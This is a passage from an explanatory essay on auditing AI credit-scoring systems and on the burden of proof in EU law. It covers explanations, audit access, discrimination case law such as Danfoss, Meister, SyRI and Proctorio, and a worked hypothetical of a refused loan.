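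The safeguards can prevent an outside auditor from repeating the calculation. The company must not give other parties access to these data, and must delete them once it has corrected the bias or the retention period has ended. The auditor may therefore see only a table of results. The company should at least save the test's code, the number of people in each group and the results, none of which identifies anyone. It could also have the auditor watch the test or specify it in advance.

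### Whether people can detect discrimination from explanations

Explanations may not help affected people or their advisers notice discrimination and alert an authority, though much of the case for a right to explanation assumes that they will. *Discrimination Exposed?* (Skirzynski, Danks and Ustun, 2025) tested this assumption. Ustun reports that the explanations did not help people detect discriminatory predictions, even after training and even when the researchers controlled what participants believed. An applicant reading a letter at home will never have such good conditions, so the result is hard to blame on careless or uninformed readers.

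Extra material may make people less likely to notice a problem. In *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models* (2026), people judged whether law graduates would pass the bar exam, with help from a model that relied heavily on race and family income. Across all groups, they agreed with the model in about 74% of cases and were right in about 67%. In the baseline group, 12 of 28 people reported problems with race or gender in the model's predictions, more than in either group that saw extra material. Only three participants, one in each group, showed even a partial understanding of what drove the model's predictions.

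*Bridging Fairness and Explainability* (2025), a quantitative study of hate-speech detection models, however, found that explanations could flag biased predictions, although they were less reliable for choosing the fairest of several models. A biased hate-speech detector may react to a word such as the name of a religion, which then stands out in the explanation. Credit data rarely contain anything so obvious. Part-time work, for example, looks like an ordinary financial fact unless the reader knows how it relates to sex.

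*From Explaining to Diagnosing* (Fahimi, State and Kasirzadeh, 2025), which includes credit scoring among its cases, gives explanations a more limited role. An explanation can help reveal bias that the system produces or that reflects inequality in society, depending on who receives it, what resources they have and how good the method is. That fits the part-time example, where a consumer organisation that reads "part-time work" in 50 letters gains a reason to ask for group figures but still needs those figures.

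### What access auditors need

An auditor who can run the model has a better source than the bank's explanations, as Bordt and colleagues argued. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) compares auditors who can only query a system and read its outputs with auditors who can also examine its inner workings, such as the fitted parameters. It also considers access to material such as code, training data, documentation and the developer's own test results. Both kinds of additional access allow much closer scrutiny than queries alone, and an audit report should state which kinds the auditor had.

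For the heating loan, the auditor would need only queries to check the counterfactual in the refusal letter or to see what happens when only the applicant's sex changes. Queries would not show that the model being queried is the one that scored her in May 2028. To check that, the auditor needs the saved version and a digital fingerprint of the file, recorded when the bank began using the model. The parameters would help most if the auditor suspected a hidden rule that ordinary test cases do not trigger. They would help less with the gap between women and men, which depends on who applied and what the bank decided.

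The Act's access rules meet some of these needs better than others. Article 74(12) lists documentation and data sets but not the trained model. Annex VII, which applies to notified bodies, does allow access to trained models and their parameters, but only as a last resort. A market surveillance authority that wants the model would have to rely on its general powers to demand data and test products, and a provider might contest this. The strict conditions for access to source code are less of an obstacle in lending, because the code that trains a network reveals little about how the finished network treats part-time workers.

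An auditor of lending most needs a table with one row per application, approved or refused. Each row should contain the date, model version, inputs, score, threshold, decision, whether the officer departed from the recommendation, the applicant's sex and, for approved loans, whether the borrower repaid. The auditor can use this table to calculate approval rates for each group, split them by type of work, and see whether officers override the system more readily for some applicants than for others. The bank can produce the table without revealing the software company's code or parameters, so trade secrecy is a poor reason to withhold it from a supervisor.

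## Proof in a dispute over a decision

An auditor with the bank's full table of applications can usually find out what happened. A court has to reach a judgment either way. If nobody can establish what happened, the court applies the *burden of proof*, the rule that determines which party loses if a fact remains unproven.

The argument that a company cannot defend an AI decision it failed to document has four premises:

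1. The deployer has to give its reasons for the decision or prove that they were lawful.
2. These have to be the reasons that operated when the deployer decided.
3. If a model shaped the decision, only records can show what those reasons were.
4. The records are missing.

A deployer will lose if all four are true of it. But the bank's lawyers could dispute each one, and their chances of success depend mostly on what kind of claim the applicant brings.

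### Who has to prove what

In civil cases, claimants normally have to prove the facts they allege, as Ringelheim (2019) explains in *The burden of proof in anti-discrimination proceedings*. A private bank needs no particular reason to turn down a loan. If the applicant claims only that the bank should have lent her €12,000, she has to find a legal duty to lend and prove that the bank broke it. Missing records then hurt her case more than the bank's. The bank has to prove its reasons only where a specific rule requires it to.

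| Dispute | What the claimant must show | What the other side must prove |
|---|---|---|
| Breach of the GDPR's principles | For compensation: damage, and that the breach caused it | That it complied with the principles |
| Discrimination | Facts from which a court may presume discrimination | That it did not discriminate |
| Challenge to a public body's decision | That the decision affects her and why it may be unlawful | Its reasons, with evidence that a court can examine |
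| Harm from a defective product | Damage of a listed kind, the defect and the causal link, unless a presumption helps her | Facts that rebut any presumption |

Article 5(2) of the GDPR makes the controller responsible for complying with the data protection principles, including fairness, transparency and accuracy, and requires it to be able to demonstrate compliance. In 2023, the Court of Justice applied this rule to a damages claim that followed a hack of Bulgaria's tax agency (C-340/21). The agency, not the people whose data had leaked, had to prove whether its security measures were appropriate.

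By the same reasoning, the bank would have to prove that it took reasonable steps to keep the applicant's data accurate. That will be difficult if she suspects that the network received twelve late payments instead of two and the log is gone. She would still have to prove that the error harmed her. Article 5(2) does not oblige the bank to prove that its lending policy is sensible, because having a sensible lending policy is not a data protection principle.

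The AI Act has no rule on who must prove what in a dispute over Article 86. *The Right to an Explanation in Practice* (Metikoš and Ausloos, 2025) finds that the Act's right to an explanation leaves many legal questions open, as the GDPR's did, and looks to GDPR cases for guidance.

### Discrimination and opaque systems

EU law divides the burden of proof in discrimination cases. The person who feels wronged must establish facts "from which it may be presumed" that the respondent discriminated against her, and the respondent must then prove that it did not. The rule covers discrimination based on sex and ethnic origin in access to goods and services, including loans. It covers discrimination based on age, religion, disability and sexual orientation only in employment, so a 70-year-old who suspects age discrimination in lending depends on national law.

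Courts differ on what is enough to raise the presumption of discrimination. Ringelheim cites the Irish Labour Court, which requires only that discrimination can reasonably be inferred from the facts, even if it is not the most likely explanation. Belgium's Constitutional Court requires proof of the bad treatment and also of facts that seem to indicate an unlawful motive. Belgian law gives examples of such facts, including repeated reports to an equality body and better treatment of a comparable person without the protected characteristic. In most member states, an applicant who can show only that she is a woman and that the bank refused her would not raise the presumption.

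Proving that the official reason was false may not be enough either. Ringelheim criticises a 2016 judgment of the French Court of Cassation on a woman whose employer dismissed her after repeated sick leave. The employer said her absences had forced it to recruit someone else, which was untrue. The court still required more evidence that her illness was the cause of the dismissal. A borrower who disproves the reason given in her refusal letter could likewise need more evidence that her sex was the cause.

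An opaque decision process can help the claimant. In *Danfoss* (109/88), decided in 1989, a Danish employer paid individual supplements that left workers unable to see how it set their wages. Their union could show only that men earned nearly 7% more on average. The Court of Justice, quoted in Lousada's paper on EU discrimination law, held that if a pay system is "totally lacking in transparency" and a woman shows that women earn less than men on average across a relatively large number of employees, the employer must prove that its practice does not discriminate. In a passage Dawson quotes, the court reasoned that women would otherwise have no way to enforce equal pay, since averages were the only differences they could establish.

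The claimant in *Meister* (C-415/10) had no averages to use as evidence. Galina Meister, a systems engineer born in Russia in 1961, applied twice for a software job at the German company Speech Design, which rejected her both times without an interview or a reason. She asked the courts to make the company produce the file of the person it had hired. In its *Judgment in Case C-415/10* (2012), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that EU law gave her no right to that information. But it also held that a refusal to grant "any access" to information can be one of the facts that support a presumption of discrimination, along with others such as the employer's failure to dispute her qualifications. Germany's Federal Labour Court still dismissed her claim in 2013, so an employer's refusal to disclose information is not enough by itself to win a case.

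Neither judgment concerned an algorithm, but the reasoning in *Danfoss* applies well to credit scores, because a refused borrower cannot see how the network treats women and men, just as the Danish workers could not see how their employer set wages. A claim would still need average figures for women and men. The gap in the earlier audit example, with 30% of women and 50% of men approved, would be strong evidence, but an individual borrower will normally need an equality body or a consumer organisation to get it. A bank that sends every applicant a proper letter could also answer that its system is not "totally" opaque. A good letter, if accurate, therefore gives the bank some protection against a shift in the burden of proof.

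### Public bodies and the right to an effective remedy

Public bodies usually have to give reasons for their decisions before anyone has made a case against them. Article 41 of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights imposes this duty on EU institutions, and the Court of Justice treats it as a general principle that also binds national authorities when they apply EU law. Article 47 of the Charter adds the right to an effective remedy in court.

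*Ligue des droits humains* (C-333/22) shows what Article 47 requires when an authority wants to disclose as little as possible. In 2016, a Belgian authority refused a man security clearance for a job setting up and dismantling a public event because he had taken part in ten demonstrations. He later tried to find out what data the police held about him. The supervisory body for police data replied that it had carried out the necessary checks, but did not tell him the result.

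The Court of Justice of the European Union held that people must in principle be able to learn the reasons for a decision, so that they can defend their rights and decide whether it is worth going to court. A court must also be able to review the decision. States may restrict what the person learns, but the judges must still be able to examine "all the grounds and the related evidence". Under EU law on police data, the police must document why they restrict access to someone's data, and those documents must be available to the court. The Court's press release, *Judgment of the Court in Case C-333/22* (2023), gives state security and criminal investigations as examples of interests that judges may weigh against the person's procedural rights.

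BEUC relies on this judgment to argue that an explanation under the AI Act must enable people to decide whether to sue, including under discrimination law. That is a reasonable reading of Article 86's purpose. However, the judgment concerned a supervisory body's decision under police data law, and this reading does not give a private bank a public authority's general duty to justify itself.

An earlier judgment with the same name, C-817/19 from 2022, concerned the screening of air passengers. Schröder, in *Effective judicial remedy against the competent supervisory authority*, considers this judgment particularly important for AI in public administration. The Court of Justice warned that it might be impossible to understand why a self-learning program had flagged a passenger, and that this could deprive people of an effective remedy. If a public body cannot find out the reasons itself, it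 cannot give them to a court.

### SyRI, a system the court could not check

The Dutch government lost a case of this kind over SyRI (Systeem Risico Indicatie), which combined data from up to 17 categories to flag people who might be committing benefit, tax or labour-law fraud. Civil-society groups argued that the state was secretly profiling whole neighbourhoods. The state replied that SyRI merely compared existing facts using a simple decision tree. It withheld the risk model and its indicators because people might adapt their behaviour if they knew them.

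The Hague District Court (2020) found that it could not tell whether the state's description of SyRI was correct, because the state had given it no "objectively verifiable information". The state explained that the model awarded points for each indicator, with more points for less probable ones, and flagged only people who scored above a cut-off. It also said that the labour inspectorate had validated the model, but the court had no insight into that validation. The court could not judge whether the state had done enough to prevent bias against poor people or immigrants, and it found it hard to see how someone could defend themselves against a risk report. It concluded that the use of SyRI was "insufficiently transparent and verifiable" (*SyRI legislation in breach of European Convention on Human Rights*). It held that the legislation violated the right to private life and had no binding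 effect.

The court accepted some of the state's points despite the secrecy. Based on ministers' statements to parliament, it accepted that SyRI did not use deep learning at the time. It also agreed that fraud was serious enough to justify action. The judgment was about legislation that interfered with many people's private lives, so a court might demand less from a bank that has refused one loan. But the state's fear that people would adapt their behaviour was a much stronger reason to keep the model from the public than to give the judges nothing they could check.

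### Product liability and the harms it leaves out

The applicant might also consider suing the software company, since the EU recently extended product liability law to software. *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) applies to products that companies place on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. Claimants must still prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them, but the directive makes this easier in two ways.

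The first is disclosure. Once a claimant has presented enough facts to make her claim plausible, the defendant must disclose the relevant evidence it has, as far as this is necessary and proportionate. Courts can protect trade secrets during the case. They can also order a party to present its evidence in an easily understandable form, so a company could not simply hand over a file with millions of network parameters.

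The directive also contains presumptions. A court must presume that a product is defective if:

- the defendant fails to disclose relevant evidence;
- the product breaks mandatory safety rules meant to prevent this kind of harm; or
- an obvious malfunction caused the damage.

If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult despite disclosure, the claimant may need to show only that a defect or a causal link is likely. The defendant can rebut any resulting presumption.

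These rules only partly solve the problem of missing records. A company that has lawfully deleted its logs no longer has them at its disposal, so it can argue that it has not failed to disclose anything. Its position is weaker if its product never had a legally required logging function. Recital 46 of the directive treats that as a breach of mandatory safety rules, which leads to a presumption of defectiveness.

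The rules hardly matter for the refused loan, because the directive compensates only for death, personal injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property, and the loss or corruption of non-professional data. It does not cover purely financial loss or discrimination. If the applicant developed medically recognised depression after the refusal, that would be a listed harm, but she would also have to show that the credit score lacked the safety that people may expect, which would be hard to argue. The directive is much better suited to cases such as that of a hospital patient whom doctors moved out of intensive care too early because a defective tool had underestimated the risk.

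In September 2022, the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive that might have covered part of this gap for claims based on fault. Courts could have ordered providers and deployers of high-risk systems to disclose evidence, and could have presumed a breach of duty by those that did not comply. Under certain conditions, courts could also have presumed that the fault caused the system's output. National law would have determined which harms counted, so discrimination could have been among them. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and did so later that year. Outside data protection and discrimination law, someone seeking damages for a refused loan therefore depends on national liability rules.

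### Reasons supplied afterwards

Only the original reasons count in some disputes, but not in all. They are decisive under the GDPR, where the controller must explain the procedure "actually applied", and for EU institutions, which in principle must give their reasons together with the decision and cannot supply missing reasons later in court. Under German administrative law, however, an authority can supply a missing statement of reasons until the end of the last court instance that hears evidence.

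Discrimination law gives respondents even more freedom to justify a decision afterwards. In *Schönheit and Becker* (2003), the Court of Justice considered German pension rules that disadvantaged part-time civil servants, most of whom were women. It held that the state could justify the difference with reasons other than those it gave when it adopted the rules. A bank could likewise collect default figures on part-time workers after a complaint and use them to defend its use of part-time work as an input.

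Late evidence of an old reason is different from a new reason. If the loan officer's note from 3 May 2028 turns up in January 2029, it is late, but it still records what the officer thought in May. The 40% debt limit from an earlier example is a new reason, because nobody looked at it when refusing the loan. If the applicant claims that the bank refused her because she is a woman, the court has to find out what played a part in the refusal, and a reason that the bank's lawyers found eight months later is of little use. The court may also ask why the bank never mentioned it before.

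### Running the model again

The bank's lawyers could also argue that written records are not the only evidence, because a saved model can be tested at any time, whereas a person's motives can't be recovered once she has forgotten them. If the bank runs version 2.3 on the applicant's data and gets 584, it has better evidence of how the score was produced than most employers have of why they rejected someone. It can also change one input at a time to see which ones affected the score, and if the model is a scorecard, a judge could do this by hand.

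The bank can rerun the saved model on the saved inputs, which is a good argument against requiring a written explanation from the day of the decision. The bank still needs records, because the saved model and inputs are themselves records. If any part of them has changed since the decision, the rerun does not establish how the system reached it.

| What has changed since the refusal | What a rerun shows | What may fill the gap |
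|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Her score, and the score for any other inputs | Nothing needed for the score |
| The model | How the new model treats her old data | A copy at the software company, or test reports on the old version |
| Her data | How the old model treats her new data | Her application form, payslips and bank statements |
| The threshold | Her score, but not the recommendation | The dated credit policy, or other decisions from the same week |

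A bank's other decisions can help show what threshold it applied. Suppose the bank has lost its credit policy from May 2028 but still has 200 decisions from that week. If it approved nearly everyone above 622 and refused nearly everyone below 617, the threshold must have been close to 620. An applicant who scored 584 was well below that, so the exact figure doesn't matter in their case.

A lost model is harder to replace. The software company could retrain the network on the old training data, but unless it saved the random seed and the exact software, the result would be similar to version 2.3, not identical. It could train 20 such networks and score the applicant with each. If her scores ranged from 571 to 603, a court might well accept that the original would also have put her below 620, but a range of 580 to 640 would prove very little.

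Language models add a difficulty because many generate their words partly at random. A model that recommended refusal in May may recommend approval when the bank reruns it on the same file. A hundred reruns would show how often it recommends refusing applications like hers, but not which considerations led to the refusal in May. Rerunning a model also cannot show what the loan officer thought. The officer could testify, but a sentence written on the day of the decision would be more convincing than testimony given eight months and hundreds of files later.

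### When partial records are enough

Whether records are missing depends on the company. Courts weigh whatever evidence there is, and a deployer can win with an incomplete file. One did so in a Dutch case about exam software, although an equality body decided that case, not a court.

Robin Pocornie, a student at VU Amsterdam, had trouble logging in to online exams during the pandemic. The university used Proctorio, which checks by webcam whether a face is present, and she suspected it failed to detect her because of her dark skin. In December 2022, the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights found enough evidence to presume discrimination, mainly because research had shown that such software works less well on darker skin. Erasmus Magazine's *Anti cheating software could be racist says human rights institute* (2022) reports that the study commissioned for Proctorio was not public and that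 the university had given no figures on other students' average login times. The institute gave the university ten weeks to refute the presumption.

The university then submitted a statistical report by one of its own professors. It won in October 2023, in a ruling that NL Times' *Anti-cheating software was not biased against VU student's skin color* (2023) describes as non-binding. According to Erasmus Magazine, the university showed that the student's problems had other causes, including a poor internet connection. But VU Amsterdam's *Ruling Netherlands Institute for Human Rights* (2023) acknowledges that the institute found the university had not handled her complaint carefully enough.

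Bits of Freedom's *Monthly update on human rights & tech* (2023) objects that the institute looked at Pocornie's case in isolation and did not examine whether the software discriminates in general. The digital rights group had analysed the professor's report and thought it did not prove the software was fair. Its objection is reasonable as a criticism of the software's use, but the ruling also shows that a respondent can defend itself with evidence about one person. A university that can show why this student could not log in does not have to settle how well face detection works for everyone. The university was fortunate that such evidence still existed, because it had to rebut the presumption long after the exams.

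Good records do not help a company whose rule is unlawful. In Bologna, three trade unions sued the delivery company Deliveroo over the score that determined when its riders could book shifts. *Behind the scenes of Deliveroo's algorithm* (Purificato, 2021) describes the system. Riders with the best scores could book from 11 a.m. on Sundays, while others had to wait until 3 or 5 p.m. and choose from the shifts that were left. Riders lost points if they booked a shift, did not cancel at least 24 hours ahead and then failed to log in within 15 minutes of its start. They lost the points whatever the reason, even if they were on strike, ill or caring for a sick child.

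In December 2020, the court held that the system discriminated, and ordered Deliveroo to pay damages and publish the ruling. Deliveroo had stopped using the system that November, but the court still ruled on the period before. More detailed logs would not have helped the company, because an accurate explanation of a lower score, such as "You did not log in for your shift on Friday", would have confirmed the unions' complaint that the system ignored why people were absent.

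### The refused loan in a discrimination claim

In January 2029, the applicant sues the bank for sex discrimination. In this example, she works part-time, as do most of the women who apply to the bank. An equality body has obtained the bank's approval rates, which show the gap from the audit example, and the bank has ignored her two letters asking for its reasons. Together, these facts would probably be enough for a court to presume discrimination, and the bank would then have to prove that there was none.

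Suppose first that the lender has full records. Its expert runs version 2.3 on the saved inputs and gets 584, the same score as in the log. The inputs don't include sex. As in the audit, the table of applications shows equal approval rates for women and men within each type of work. This is good evidence against direct discrimination. The officer's note, which mentions the late payments and the short time in the job, is further evidence against it.

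That leaves the claim that the network disadvantages women indirectly, through part-time work. When the expert changes only this input, the applicant's score rises by 25 points, from 584 to 609. That is 11 points short of the threshold, so on these figures she would have been refused the loan even if she had worked full-time. The bank should still justify using the input, and it presents figures showing that among borrowers with similar incomes, 11 of every 100 part-time workers defaulted, compared with 7 of every 100 full-time workers. The applicant's lawyer can reply that a different model might be as accurate and do less harm to women, which the court would have to examine. The bank has a good chance of winning.

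The same records could have lost the bank the case. If the network had refused her only because it deducted points for being a woman, as in an earlier example, the expert's rerun would have proved her case in a few minutes. Full records make it more likely that the right party wins, so they are most useful to a bank that has tested its model and knows what a rerun will show.

Now suppose that the bank has nothing but a SHAP chart, which an employee produced after the complaint. Version 2.3 no longer exists, so the employee used the current model. The bank's database had also moved on. The applicant has now been in her job for 22 months instead of 14, and one of her late payments is more than two years old and no longer counts. The chart reads:

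652 (average) − 20 (late payment) − 15 (time in job) + 6 (debts) + 4 (other inputs) = 627

The bank has explained a score that would have got her the loan. If the employee enters the data from the original application form, the current model gives 601, which is below the threshold but is not the score that led to the refusal. Neither calculation shows what version 2.3 did.

The chart would be poor evidence even if the model had stayed the same. "Other inputs" combines everything the employee did not list, including part-time work, the input most likely to disadvantage women. Part-time work might account for −12 of the total and the remaining inputs for +16, but the chart would not show this. The bank also chose the comparison group after it knew what the dispute was about, and the tests of explanation methods showed that another choice could have changed the result. Above all, a chart about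 one person cannot explain why the bank approves so many more men than women.

On this evidence the bank will probably lose, even if it never discriminated against anyone. Its best hope is the software company's technical documentation, which should still exist. If that documentation includes test reports on version 2.3 with separate results for women and men, the bank can at least show how the old model treated each group. It could also reconstruct the split between full-time and part-time workers from old application forms, and both kinds of evidence would help its defence more than a better chart.

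The result would be different if the applicant had shown the court only her sex and the refusal. Most courts would not presume discrimination from those two facts, so the bank could win without proving anything. The bank might still send her the chart to avoid being accused of refusing all information, as in *Meister*. But if she learns that the chart describes a different model and a different score, she can present this to the court as new evidence, and her lawyer will ask why the bank presented the chart as the explanation of her refusal.
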